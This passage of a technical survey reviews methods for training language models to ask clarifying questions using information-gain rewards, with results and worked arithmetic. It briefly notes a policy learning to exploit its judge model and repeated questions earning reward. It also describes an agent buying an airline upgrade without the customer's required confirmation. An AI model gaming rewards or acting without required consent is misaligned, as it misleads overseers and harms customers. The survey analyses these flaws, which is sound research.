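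Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026) make the clearest use of the correction with language models in *TIPS*. They train models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, so the information comes from documents rather than a user. The potential is the log-probability that a periodically refreshed, frozen copy of the policy assigns to any of the accepted answers. Xie and colleagues set this potential to zero at the end of each attempt. Averaged over seven sets of questions, their 7-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer 41.7% of the time, compared with 37.3% for PPO with only an outcome reward and 28.5% for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 33.6%, 30.2% and 30.9%.

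None of these baselines used the same bonus without the correction, so the comparison does not isolate the correction's effect. The source of the improvement is also unclear. Xie and colleagues set PPO to credit each turn with the sum of all later rewards, and their derivation shows that the bonus then changes a turn's credit by an amount that depends only on what happened before that turn. If the program applies the correction exactly, the bonus does not directly favour an informative search over an uninformative one. Any benefit must come from the bonus's effect on the second network's predictions and on the noise in the updates.

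The best-known methods for training models to ask users questions make no such correction. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which also trains search agents, does not make it either. It rewards each turn before the last by the change in the log-probability of the correct answer, so these rewards add up to a difference of potentials, but the final turn earns only the outcome reward. *A²TGPO* (2026) does the same.

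A final correction would not be enough to preserve the best policy in the method of Li and colleagues, because their comparison leaves out any change that the question itself causes, so the intermediate terms no longer cancel. The reward of Kong and colleagues depends on the policy's next action and is not a difference of potentials. Deng and colleagues train their questioner to maximise information gain, so there is no outcome reward whose best policy a correction could preserve.

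Li and colleagues also deliberately change the best policy, by adding a separate reward for deciding to ask. When the request is ambiguous, an attempt gains 0.3 if it contains a question and loses 0.3 otherwise. Asking any question therefore earns 0.6 more than asking none, on a scale where a perfect answer earns 1. Yi and Song (2026) prove in *HarnessMDP* that a bonus for choosing a particular kind of action can change which policy is best. They train a program to decide when a language model should gather evidence, check its work or submit an answer, and partly because of this proof, they reward it only for the final result.

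### Why separate normalisation breaks the guarantee

Information gains and outcome rewards are in different units. Li et al., Kong et al. and Wang et al. therefore standardise each separately, using the group's mean and standard deviation for that type of reward, before combining them.

Consider four attempts at the chart request. Two ask about style and two ask about the year. The mean gain is 2 bits and the standard deviation is 1, so a style question scores +1 and a question about the year scores −1. The policy is penalised for a useful question because the other questions in the group revealed more. Suppose that one of the two attempts that asked about style guesses the year correctly. The outcomes are then three successes and one failure, which standardise to +0.58 for each success and −1.73 for the failure. If both kinds of reward have equal weight:

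- asking about style averages (0.58 − 1.73) / 2 + 1 = +0.42
- asking about the year averages 0.58 − 1 = −0.42

The update therefore favours the wrong question, whatever the original weight w. Multiplying every gain by 0.01 also multiplies the standard deviation by 0.01, so the scores remain +1 and −1. The threshold of 0.25 no longer applies, and the policy is protected only if the weight on the standardised bonus is small enough. Li and colleagues multiply their gains by 0.3 before standardising them, so that factor cancels almost exactly. The weight that matters is the one they apply afterwards, which is 1.

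Adding the final bonus before standardising would not restore the guarantee. Suppose one attempt draws the chart at once, one asks about style and one asks about the year. Including the final bonus, the first attempt receives a single bonus of 4 bits, the second receives 3 bits and then 1, and the third receives 1 bit and then 3. Each attempt receives 4 bits in total, but standardising subtracts the mean bonus, 2.4 bits, once from the attempt that asked nothing and twice from each of the others. After division by the standard deviation of 1.2 bits, the attempt that asked nothing totals +1.33 and the others total −0.67 each, so the bonus now discourages asking.

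Proper shaping does not change the best behaviour. The course notes *Reward Shaping* show that it lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so the difference in value between any two actions stays the same. To keep this property, a program has to add the outcome reward, the bonuses and the final shaping term on one scale before it subtracts or divides anything.

### When to stop asking

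If the policy can ask several questions, the bonus can also affect how long it goes on. Every question takes some of the user's time, so suppose each one costs c, measured on the same scale as the outcome reward. At any point, the policy can compare two quantities:

value of answering now = best expected outcome reward given the conversation so far

value of asking = average over replies of (value of the best way to continue) − c

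The policy should stop asking when no question would give a higher expected reward than answering now, after subtracting the penalty c for each question. If only one more question is possible, the policy should ask it when its value exceeds c. When there are two possible intents and the question would reveal which one the user has, its value is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the likelier intent. With a penalty of 0.1, the policy should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure.

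An uncorrected bonus changes the condition for asking a last question to

value of the question + w × information gain > c

In the chart example, further questions have no value once the year is known. But asking about style still earns 3w, so the policy will ask if 3w exceeds the penalty per question, c. With a penalty of 0.05, any weight above about 0.017 makes the conversation too long. That is one fifteenth of the 0.25 above which a policy limited to one question asks the wrong one. The penalty doesn't correct that wrong choice, because it reduces the reward for both questions equally, and asking about style still earns more than asking about the year when w is above 0.25.

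Some systems use uncertainty itself to decide when to stop. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a kitchen robot that works out which dish a person is making. It asks a question when

entropy of its belief > cost of interrupting × log(number of plausible goals)

The cost is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages repeated interruptions. Dividing both sides by the logarithm shows that the robot compares the cost with its entropy as a share of the maximum possible. In a kitchen, most uncertainty about the dish probably affects which ingredient to fetch next, so the rule may work well there. The rule would fail for the chart, because eight equally likely styles remain after the user has named the year. The entropy is then at its maximum, so the rule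 would call for another question at any cost below 1.

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, put the cost into the score for a whole conversation:

score = 1 if the assistant identifies the right intent, otherwise 0, − cost of the assistant's words − penalties

One penalty applies when the assistant asks a redundant question after the conversation has effectively settled the user's intent. Others apply to uncertain, off-topic or contradictory replies, so an assistant can lose points because of how the simulated user behaves. The score gives no credit for information in itself. Ta and colleagues use the score to evaluate models, but a training program could use the same formula if it could detect when the intent was settled.

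### The case for changing the optimum anyway

A guarantee about the best policy is of little use if training never gets close to that policy. When every attempt in a group fails, a corrected bonus gives group-relative training no signal, while an uncorrected one still rewards the attempts that asked informative questions. Designers may reasonably accept some distortion for faster learning.

It is possible to limit the damage. Let R* and I* be the average outcome reward and total information gain of the policy that is best at the task, and let R′ and I′ be those of the policy that is best with the bonus. Since the second policy earns at least as much in total,

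R′ + w × I′ ≥ R* + w × I*, and therefore R* − R′ ≤ w × (I′ − I*)

The loss in task performance is at most w times the extra information that the second policy gathers. If the average gains lie between zero and the starting entropy, the loss is at most w × H₀. In the chart example with one question, the extra information is 2 bits, so at w = 0.25 the limit is 0.5, which is exactly what the policy loses by asking about style. At smaller weights it loses nothing, because asking about the year remains best. Experiments are needed to find how large the weight can be in practice.

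The bound also gives designers a reason to reduce the weight w during training, since the possible loss approaches zero as w does. The bonus can help early on, when the policy rarely succeeds, and the outcome reward can later correct the habits that the bonus encouraged. This correction requires reducing the weight that applies after any standardisation, then training for long enough afterwards. The policy's questions also need to vary. If the policy asks about style in every attempt, no attempt in the group shows that asking about the year works better.

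Kong and colleagues adjust the weight automatically, but their rule does not fade the bonus out over time. They multiply the standardised bonus by a factor that is 0.5 when all the outcomes in a group are the same and falls towards zero as they spread out. How far it falls depends on a setting called the temperature. For outcomes of 0 or 1, the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, so the factor can fall only to 0.38 at a temperature of 1 but to less than 0.01 at a temperature of 0.1. When every attempt succeeds, the outcomes are all the same, so the factor is 0.5 and the rewards push the policy only towards more informative questions, even though it has already mastered the task.

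Another reason to accept a change in the best policy is that the original is best only according to the outcome reward, which may leave out things users care about. If a user who asked for a chart would be annoyed to receive it in the wrong style, asking about style has value that the outcome reward doesn't measure. M R and colleagues address this by rewarding the assistant for the share of withheld details it recovers, which requires a training environment where those details are recorded.

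## Training on a listed set of possible goals

A training environment's record of withheld details may list the intents a user could have, or the facts a request omits. With such a list, a program can often compute a reply's information gain by counting, without using the policy's probabilities.

### Choosing labels for a customer-service menu

Researchers tried this before large language models were common. *Interactive Question Clarification in Dialogue via Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes a customer-service system at Ant Financial, a Chinese financial company. Up to 30% of sessions involved ambiguous requests, such as "How to apply". The system replied with six short labels, and the user could click the one that fitted. Experts compiled the list of intents the system could handle. Ten experts also marked which intents each of 40,000 ambiguous requests might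 express, and the program treated the marked intents as equally likely.

The policy chose the labels one at a time. Its reward for a complete menu was

reward = share of the possible intents that the labels cover + information gain

Coverage alone has an obvious weakness. Suppose "How to apply" could refer to four products. The label "apply" covers all four, but a click on it leaves the same 2 bits of uncertainty as before. Four labels that each name a product cover the same intents and leave no uncertainty. When coverage was the only reward, the policy did offer "apply", "register" and "credit card". With information gain included, it offered "credit card", "loan" and "QR code". (The printed formula for the gain has its sign reversed, which would favour "apply", so this is probably a misprint.)

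The policy learned from a tree search that tried many sequences of labels and scored them with the reward. On new requests, its menus covered 57.2% of the possible intents, compared with 51.5% for a model trained to copy a single best menu for each request. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to training the second model on only one menu per request when many menus earn similar rewards.

They then compared the two rewards on live traffic for two weeks. Adding information gain raised the share of menus on which users clicked a label from 62.6% to 66.4%. The rate of transfers to human agents fell only from 14.5% to 14.2%. It was 15.4% in a version without menus, so most of the total reduction came from offering a menu.

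In later work, a language model writes the questions itself. *Sherlock Your Queries* (2025) trains a model to refine a search query by asking the user yes/no questions. The training uses reinforcement learning with a reward for expected information gain.

### Even splits in Twenty Questions

In the game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an item and the other tries to identify it by asking yes/no questions. Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024), in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, used a version in which the questioner sees a list of eight candidates. They scored each question by its *expected information gain*, the average gain over the possible answers:

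- a question that splits the list 4–4: 1 bit
- a question that splits it 2–6: 0.81 bits
- a question that splits it 1–7: 0.54 bits

Averaging the information gain over the possible answers removes the effect of luck. "Is it the tiger?" gains 3 bits if the answer is yes, which happens one time in eight, and 0.19 bits if it is no. A program can calculate the average here because it can work out the answer for every candidate on the list.

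A single model, Llama 2-Chat 7B, proposed questions, answered them for the hidden item, and labelled each question "yes" or "no" for all eight candidates. The program sampled questions until one split the list evenly, then paired that question with others worth less than 0.8 bits. With eight candidates, only questions that separate at most one item from the rest fall below this threshold, so each pair contrasted an ideal question with a clearly poor one. Mazzaccara and colleagues trained the model on 55,000 pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

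For new items from familiar categories, success rose from 56.7% to 68.9%, and successful games took 5.2 questions on average instead of 7.1. The model was still far from optimal, since three questions that each split the candidates evenly can identify one item among eight. For celebrities, a category absent from training, success hardly changed (71.1% to 72.2%), though successful games were 2.5 questions shorter. With 29 candidates, success rose from 17.2% to 31.0%, even though the average gain per question fell slightly.

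Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogues made up entirely of ideal questions shortened successful games further, to 4.6 questions, but the success rate fell to 46.6%, so imitating good questions was not enough. Judging from the dialogues, the DPO model seemed to have become better at using negative answers. After a "no" to its first question, it asked about the category that remained, whereas the original model tended to ask something uninformative.

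Later versions of the game drop the list. In *GuessingGame* (2025), the questioner asks free-form questions about an object without seeing any candidates. Information gain is measured either from a belief over concepts or by filtering candidates with ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Across 858 games, an increase of one standard deviation in information gain was associated with a 43% shorter expected game. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), the agent knows only that the secret is a frequent English noun. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it receives a category and may get "maybe" as an answer. DPO is also still used for tasks of this kind, as in a 2025 study by Tajwar and colleagues cited in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026).

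### Nous and the attributes of a diagram

Nous, which Sun and colleagues trained to ask about scientific diagrams, has to recover a whole specification rather than one item. To build the list of attributes and their probabilities, the researchers started with about a million figures from scientific papers. Image models and three PhD students narrowed these to 1,100 schematic diagrams. The researchers used 1,000 of them for the starting probabilities (the *prior*) and the training tasks, and the other 100 for the test.

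The prior comes from counting examples, which is one reason to treat the attributes as independent. Counting each attribute separately allows new combinations, and the attributes' entropies add up to more than 120 bits. If the program counted whole diagrams instead, it would give all the probability to the 1,000 it had seen, so any new design would have zero probability and the entropy could not exceed log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence may lead the model to ask redundant questions to confirm what it could have inferred.

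During training, a simulated user with a complete specification answers questions using fixed templates. A second language model extracts attribute values from each answer, and the program adds up the prior entropies of the attributes that the answer settles. Several models propose questions at the same point in a conversation, and the program stores the whole group with its rewards. Nous starts from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and learns from these stored groups by *offline* group-relative training, without generating new attempts. Each question receives its own reward, which does not depend on the finished diagram.

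Every test conversation began with the request "I want to create a scientific diagram" and ended when the model wrote a full description. Image generators turned the descriptions into drawings, and human judges compared pairs of drawings against the original figure. A separate tool scored drawings from 0 to 1 on features such as accuracy and readability.

| Model | Turns | Information gain | Share of comparisons won | Drawing score |
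|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nous, offline group-relative training | 20.3 | 120.5 bits | 68% | 0.76 |
| Nous, online group-relative training | 22.0 | 115.8 bits | 69% | 0.77 |
| Nous, DPO | 21.5 | 111.3 bits | 59% | 0.74 |
| Nous, fine-tuned on the best questions | 17.1 | 94.3 bits | 49% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 with example questions | 22.6 | 93.5 bits | 45% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-235B with example questions | 19.5 | 90.5 bits | 36% | 0.67 |

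The table includes only the comparisons that human judges made using images from one of the two generators. The last two columns are better evidence of success than information gain, which was the training objective. In those columns, the offline and online versions did about equally well, although offline training took 28.5 hours and online training took 93. Nous also did better than GPT-5, but every version of Nous had extra training in writing the final description, which the prompted models lacked. That may explain why the fine-tuned version scored 0.72 and GPT-5 scored 0.65, although they gathered almost the same amount of information.

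A comparison between two versions of Nous avoids this problem. Sun and colleagues trained one version with a simpler reward of one point for every attribute settled. It stopped after 13.6 turns on average, having gathered 97.1 bits, while the entropy-trained version had gathered 99.1 bits by turn 10. Its drawings scored 0.63, compared with 0.76 for the entropy-trained version, and human judges preferred them in 28% of comparisons, compared with 68%. So the way a reward weights the attributes matters a good deal, even when the list is the same.

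The results varied little with the user's expertise. A simulated expert who used precise terms needed 20.3 turns to reach a drawing score of 0.76, and a simulated novice who gave vague descriptions needed 24.1 turns to reach 0.74. Ten people then completed 100 tasks in each of two settings. They averaged 17.3 turns and a score of 0.75 when they started from nothing, and 7.6 turns and a score of 0.74 when they started from a draft. All ten had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers gave each of them a reference image to work from, so the test does not cover people who are still forming an idea.

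Imperfect answers during training also did little harm. In the standard test, a version of Nous trained with a vague simulated user gathered 117.1 bits, and one trained with a simulated user who added irrelevant remarks gathered 115.8. Irrelevant remarks earn no reward because they don't settle any attribute.

The benefit was smaller in a second domain, planning passages of novels. There, Nous gathered 13% more information than an untrained GPT model given example questions, but used 37% more turns. Sun and colleagues suggest that language models have already learned how stories usually go, and that the method works best when a task has a definite structure and the user has a specific goal that is hard to express.

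### What summed entropy rewards

Because the reward is a sum, a question can receive a higher reward by settling several attributes at once. In one stored group of eight questions from the training data, five were nearly identical questions about what scientific concept the diagram should illustrate, and their rewards ranged from 6.78 to 16.83 bits. A question about the overall visual structure received 4.09 bits, and one about the type of diagram received 1.32. An attribute counted from 1,000 figures can contribute at most 10 bits, so the answer worth 16.83 bits must have settled at least two attributes.

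The broad question did well because the simulated user volunteered details beyond the concept. A reply of only "photosynthesis" would not have settled the layout or the number of components. The ten human participants needed fewer turns than the simulated expert because they often described several attributes in one reply, but they had the finished image in front of them.

The same group shows how noisy the reward can be. After standardisation, the highest-reward wording of the question about the concept has an advantage of +1.65 and the lowest-reward wording has −0.17, so the update encourages one wording and slightly discourages another with the same meaning. Averaging over many possible replies, as in the Twenty Questions experiment, would reduce this noise but require more simulated answers.

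The sum also ignores how much each attribute matters to the user. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 figures are in colour and 50 in greyscale. This attribute has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so a question about it earns 0.29 bits even if the reply reveals that the user's journal prints only in greyscale. A question about which of 16 equally common colour palettes the user prefers earns 4 bits, 14 times as much. The likelihood gain would do better here, giving log₂(1/0.05) = 4.3 bits for the greyscale reply, but it would also ignore how serious a mistake would be for the user.

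### When a judge counts the candidates

Yang and colleagues, whose system outlines objects in images and videos, compute two information terms from a judge model's counts of the remaining candidates. They add these terms, with a weight of 0.5, to the reward for locating the object and then standardise the total, which keeps the two rewards on one scale. However, each conversation receives a single total, so its useful and wasted questions get the same credit.

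Another component is meant to separate them. The judge writes advice about how to ask better questions, and the program measures how much this advice would have changed the probability of each word the policy wrote. In attempts that score above the group's average, the program gives more credit to words that the advice makes more probable.

Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on only 120 examples and tested it on 1,500 ambiguous requests about videos. Accuracy here is the average of two scores out of 100, one for overlap with the true object and one for how closely the outlines match.

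| Training | Accuracy | Questions per request |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.4 | not reported |
| Outcome reward only | 46.4 | 3.8 |
| Outcome reward and information terms | 48.9 | 2.8 |
| The same, with the judge's advice | 52.0 | 2.5 |

The outcome reward produced most of the improvement in accuracy. The information terms added 2.5 points and cut the number of questions by about a quarter. Without them, the policy often repeated itself. In one case, it asked whether the person to outline was on the left, in the middle or on the right. The user replied "the one on the right", and the policy asked the same question twice more before reaching its limit of five questions.

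When five people replaced the simulated user on 150 requests, accuracy was 55.1, compared with 53.6 for the simulation. This supports the simulated answers but does not check the judge's counts. Accuracy fell from 52.0 to 45.3 when the simulated user in training had 4 billion parameters instead of 32 billion. The same model also acts as judge and adviser, so the experiment does not show which role caused the drop.

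### Lists of missing facts

A request for a long document usually has too many possible meanings for a short list, but a program can list the facts the request leaves out. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses writing tasks that 266 professionals contributed to an existing dataset. The policy sees the objective and the background facts, while only the simulated user sees the recommended procedure and the requirements for the finished document.

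After each question, the simulated user names the hidden sentences it would use to answer:

reward = 1 if the answer uses at least one hidden sentence, otherwise 0

Unlike the reward for Nous, this one gives no extra credit for uncovering many facts at once. But it rewards a repeated question each time it elicits the same hidden sentence, because the set of hidden sentences stays the same throughout the conversation. Removing each sentence from the set once it has been elicited would fix this flaw.

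Huang and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen-2.5-7B to ask questions, and had GPT-4o write the final document in every test. When the PPO-trained model asked the questions, the documents met 65% of the checklist items on average, compared with 50% for the untrained model and 46% after fine-tuning on synthetic conversations. Three annotators compared 30 pairs of outputs and preferred the trained model's questions in 62% of cases and those of o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, in 20%. They had been told to favour questions that would inspire a brainstorming session, which is a different aim from finding missing facts quickly.

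The choice of what to hide also affects what the policy learns to ask. When asked to plan maths lessons, the trained model asked how to structure them for pupils of different abilities. The simulated user could answer from the hidden procedure, but a teacher might have expected the model to work out the structure itself.

*IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models to build the list. Its policy asks questions before a *deep research* agent starts on a report, for which the agent may search the web for half an hour. One model removes details from a full request and records them as intents. It then compares the request with the rubric for grading the report and adds requirements that depend on the user's preferences. Another model arranges these intents into a graph of questions, some of which become relevant only after others are answered. This produced 371 paths through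 the graphs and 2,347 turns of dialogue from 50 tasks.

The main part of the reward measures how similar a question is to the closest listed intent that is due at that point, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. A smaller part favours asking one thing at a time. In the second stage of training, a question that repeats an earlier one or leaves the topic receives a penalty instead of the similarity score. The reward is only a stand-in for information gain, because the similarity score does not depend on the user's reply.

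In simulated conversations of nine turns, 36.4% of the policy's questions matched a listed intent, and together they covered 27.5% of the intents. The best competing method reached 21.1% and 18.5%. (The definitions given for these two measures seem to be swapped, but the results for different conversation lengths fit the usual meanings.) Without the penalties, the share of matching questions fell to 12.7%. It fell to 3.6% when a language model, rather than the similarity measure, judged the questions.

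The reports improved as well. With OpenAI's research agent, the overall score rose from 36.6 to 44.9 out of 100, while OpenAI's own clarifying questions brought it to 40.3. Part of the gain over asking nothing comes from the test's design. The simulated user's answers draw on the same rubric that graders apply to the report, so a good question can reveal the marking criteria. The improvement was smaller in a separate test based on the profiles of real users, where the same agent's score for fit to the user rose from 5.29 to 6.10.

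### What a list provides and what it costs

The main advantage of a list is that the belief about the user's goal can be kept outside the policy. In Nous, the starting probabilities come from a fixed table of counts, and the entropy falls only when an answer settles an attribute, so training cannot increase the reward by making the policy more confident. This safeguard is weaker where a language model decides what an answer has ruled out or which hidden facts the answer used. Even if that model stays fixed during training, the policy can learn to ask questions that cause the model to make errors.

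The drawback is that somebody has to build a list for each domain. Ant Financial's system needed its own catalogue of intents and 40,000 annotated requests. Nous would need new attributes and new counts for a different kind of design, and Sun and colleagues leave inferring attributes from conversations to future work. Luo and colleagues automate more of the process, but their intents still depend on detailed requests and grading rubrics.

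An incomplete list can also teach the policy to avoid useful questions. In Luo and colleagues' simulation, a question that differs too much from every listed intent gets a reply that it is unimportant or irrelevant, and in the second stage it also gets a penalty. If the list omits something that real users care about, the policy learns not to ask about it.

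## Training on the likelihood of the true goal or correct answer

A program can reward questions without a list of every intent a user might have. For each training conversation, it needs one text, either a description of what the simulated user wants or the answer the user should receive. A scorer assigns that text a probability, and a question earns credit if the user's reply raises that probability. Researchers first used this measure to select whole conversations to imitate, and later to reward individual web searches and individual questions to users.

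### Keeping the best of ten conversations

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to ask about a person's circumstances before answering everyday requests, such as for a book recommendation or help with a job interview. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 110 fictional people, including June, who owns a small bistro in Brooklyn and is struggling to keep it open. It then used these profiles to write 25,500 *gold responses*, each tailored to one person and one request, which serve as the correct answers.

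The training repeats one cycle:

1. The policy, which starts as Mistral 7B, holds ten conversations about each request with a simulated user who has the profile. A conversation contains at most three questions.
2. The original, untrained model computes the log-probability of the gold response after each conversation.
3. The program keeps the conversation with the highest value and discards the other nine.
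4. The current policy writes a response to the request, based on the conversation that the program kept.
5. A fresh copy of the original model learns to imitate the questions and this response, and becomes the policy for the next cycle.

The program compares the log-probabilities without subtracting the value measured before the conversation. All ten conversations begin with the same request and have the same target, so the subtraction would shift every value by the same amount and wouldn't change which conversation wins. The method also doesn't score individual questions, so if the winning conversation contains one good question and two useless ones, the model learns to imitate all three.

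After two cycles, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's in 72% of comparisons. With weaker simulated users in the test, the figure peaked at 65% and 62%. GPT-4 also wrote the profiles and the gold responses used as targets, so it may favor the trained model's responses because they resemble its own.

Better questions seem to account for only part of this result. In another test, the original model wrote both responses, one after a conversation led by the trained model and one after a conversation it led itself. GPT-4 preferred the response based on the trained model's questions in 57% of comparisons after two cycles and in 50% after three. Andukuri and colleagues point out that the original model had never learned to use the replies, so this test may understate the questions' value. Even so, much of the 72% probably comes from the trained model making better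 use of what users tell it.

Andukuri and colleagues also checked how much of the rise in log-probability was specific to the user, by having a different invented person answer the questions. The log-probability of the gold response still rose from cycle to cycle, though it stayed much lower than with the right person. They suggest this is because the profiles overlap. For example, June's replies about food can help predict a good response for Reece, a semi-retired criminal profiler who is learning to cook. The questions may also bring up topics that the gold response covers, which would make it more predictable whoever replies.

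Step 4 was essential because without it the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. When the model imitated the gold responses instead of its own, its win rate fell and then settled at 50%. Gold responses are useful for scoring questions, but they are poor texts to imitate because they refer to facts about the person that never came up in the conversation, so a model that imitates them learns to make such facts up.

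### Rewarding each search

Wang and colleagues applied the measure to single turns in IGPO, which trains agents to answer factual questions by searching the web. After each search, the program adds a stock remark to the conversation that there is now enough information to answer, followed by the correct answer, and computes the answer's log-probability. The reward for the search is the change in this log-probability since the previous turn. The program then standardises the rewards and credits each search with the sum of its own reward and all later ones, including the outcome reward.

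The log-probability of the answer after every turn can be computed in one pass through the finished conversation. The program adds several copies of the answer to the end and scores each copy using only the text up to a different turn. Wang and colleagues measured an increase in total training time of less than 0.02%.

They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the word overlap, out of 100, between the agent's answers and the correct ones, averaged over seven sets of questions.

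| Reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Likelihood gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

Combining the two rewards works far better than using either alone, especially in the smaller model. Wang and colleagues explain that a weak model rarely finds the right answer, so the outcome reward often gives every attempt in a group the same score.

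At both sizes, the likelihood gain alone did better than the outcome reward alone on the four question sets that require combining several facts, and slightly worse on the three that mostly ask for a single fact. This suggests that credit for intermediate steps helps most when a question takes several steps to answer.

Wang and colleagues also take the result for the gain alone as evidence that agents do not learn to exploit this reward. This may not hold for conversations with users. A search engine returns documents that match the query without access to the correct answer, but a simulated user has the hidden intent in its instructions and may reveal it in response to an empty question.

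A large gain does not guarantee a usable answer. *CIGPO* (2026), a follow-up for agents that read evidence over several turns, measured the total gain of 3,972 attempts. The average was 4.06 for correct answers and 2.10 for wrong ones, but it was 2.97 for attempts that broke the required format and so received no reward for their answer. Part of the difference between correct and wrong answers may come from easier questions, which would raise both the gain and the success rate. Another follow-up, *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026), uses the gain to decide which unfinished attempts to continue during training.

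### A clarifier for customer service

Deng and colleagues applied the measure to questions for users. They tested it on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent looks up and changes records for a shop or an airline. A separate model, the *clarifier*, asks the questions, and the agent stays unchanged. After each of the agent's tool calls, such as a database lookup, the clarifier reads the conversation and the call's result, then writes either "NO" or one question for the customer.

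The training data come from 500 conversations in the retail training set. Deng and colleagues took the first 16 steps of each and kept 2,676 points at which the clarifier, Qwen3-1.7B, must decide whether to ask. At each point, it produces eight alternatives, and a simulated user replies to each one, withholding information when a question is vague. The reward is the rise in the average per-token log-probability of the customer's true goal.

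Staying silent earns a reward of exactly zero. A question that only gets the customer to repeat the request can earn slightly less, like the −0.05 in the sneaker example, and the update then makes silence more likely. The clarifier can therefore learn when to ask without labels for ambiguous requests or a fixed penalty for each question. Training never directly rewarded task success, which the success rates below measure.

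| Clarifier | Retail | Airline | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's ratings | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on likelihood only | 15.6% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on likelihood gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| None, with the full goal stated at the start | 20.0% | 16.0% | 18.0% | 0 |

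The clearest effect of training is that the clarifier asks fewer questions. The untrained clarifier asked 4.2 questions per task and slightly lowered the agent's success rate, while the trained one asked 1.3 and raised it from 15.4% to 17.8%. The improvement is small, at about two more successes on the 115 retail tasks and one or two more on the 50 airline tasks per run.

The last row helps explain why. The agent, Qwen3-8B, succeeded in only 18.0% of tasks even when the customer stated everything at the start. Most of its failures have causes other than missing information about the customer, so any clarifier can help only a little.

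A language model judge rated the questions for quality and relevance. The clarifier trained on these ratings did as well on retail tasks as the one trained on likelihood gain, but its success rate was only 8.0% on airline tasks, which training never included.

The trained clarifier also helped agents that were not used in its training. Across five agents, including much larger models from DeepSeek, Deng and colleagues report that average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, or 3.7 points, with 0.3 more steps per task. (Their figures for the individual agents average 27.0%, which would make the gain 3.4 points.) Success rose by 5.4 points on airline tasks and 1.4 points on retail tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, the trained clarifier reached 39.7%, about the same as the 39.6% for an untrained Qwen3-8B clarifier, but it asked only 0.7 questions per task, compared with 2.7.

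Training may have led the clarifier to stay silent too often. In a separate experiment, Deng and colleagues sampled clarifications up to a fixed maximum. Average success peaked at over 21% with an intermediate limit, then levelled off or declined. That peak exceeds both the 17.8% reached when the clarifier decided for itself whether to clarify and the result when the full goal was stated at the start. Deng and colleagues suggest that an agent may handle details better when they arrive one at a time.

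Calling the clarifier only after a tool call can delay a question until the agent has already acted. In one airline conversation, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600, but it was unclear whether the limit covered the upgrade or the whole trip. The clarifier's question came after the agent had bought the upgrade. The price turned out to be acceptable, but the agent had broken the airline's rule that customers must confirm such a change first.

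### What the likelihood-only run can show

The likelihood-only run used the log-probability of the true goal after the exchange as the reward, without subtracting the log-probability before it. Average success fell to 12.8%. Deng and colleagues conclude that this likelihood alone does not encourage informative questions, but the arithmetic of group-relative training makes that conclusion doubtful.

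All the alternatives in a group share the same starting log-probability, so subtracting it does not change their advantages, just as it would not change the winner in STaR-GATE. The subtraction can make a difference only in how the program scores silence.

In the sneaker example, the goal's average log-probability was −3.26 before any question, −2.62 after the question about payment and −3.32 after the request for confirmation. Suppose a group contains both questions and one silent attempt. The table shows each reward minus the group's mean.

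| Attempt | Likelihood gain | Likelihood only, silence scored −3.26 | Likelihood only, silence scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how the customer will pay | +0.45 | +0.45 | −0.64 |
| Asks the customer to confirm | −0.25 | −0.25 | −1.34 |
| Stays silent | −0.20 | −0.20 | +1.98 |

If silence receives the log-probability of the goal without any exchange, the two rewards are equivalent. If it receives zero, it scores higher than every question, because log-probabilities are negative. A fixed score well below −3.32 would make even the request for confirmation score higher than silence.

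Deng and colleagues do not report which score they used for silence. Zero seems unlikely, since it would have taught the clarifier to stop asking, and the clarifier still asked 2.4 questions per task. A low score would fit that number better. Chance may also have contributed, as the gap between 12.8% and 17.8% corresponds to about three retail tasks and fewer than four airline tasks. The run does not show that subtracting the earlier value leads to better questions. The subtraction matters because it gives silence a natural score of zero.

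### Comparing the answer with and without the reply

In the systems of Deng and colleagues, one model asks and another acts. CIGAsk, the method of Li and colleagues, trains a single policy to do both. Its frozen scorer computes

gain = log P(correct answer given history, question and reply) − log P(correct answer given history and question, with the reply masked)

Both terms include the question, so any effect of its wording alone cancels out. The simulated user is instructed not to state any figures. Otherwise, a reply containing "73,260" in the tax example would produce a very large gain because the scorer could copy the number.

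The gain can range only from −0.5 to 2.0 nats. An increase of 2 nats multiplies the probability of the answer by about 7.4, so a question that makes the answer ten times as probable earns as much as one that makes it a thousand times as probable.

Li and colleagues give a separate reward for asking about ambiguous requests, and the policy's decision whether to ask depends on it. When the request is clear, the policy receives a penalty of 0.3 for asking a question and zero for not asking. This reward and the score for the final answer apply to every word the policy writes in a conversation, while the information gain applies only to the question that produced it.

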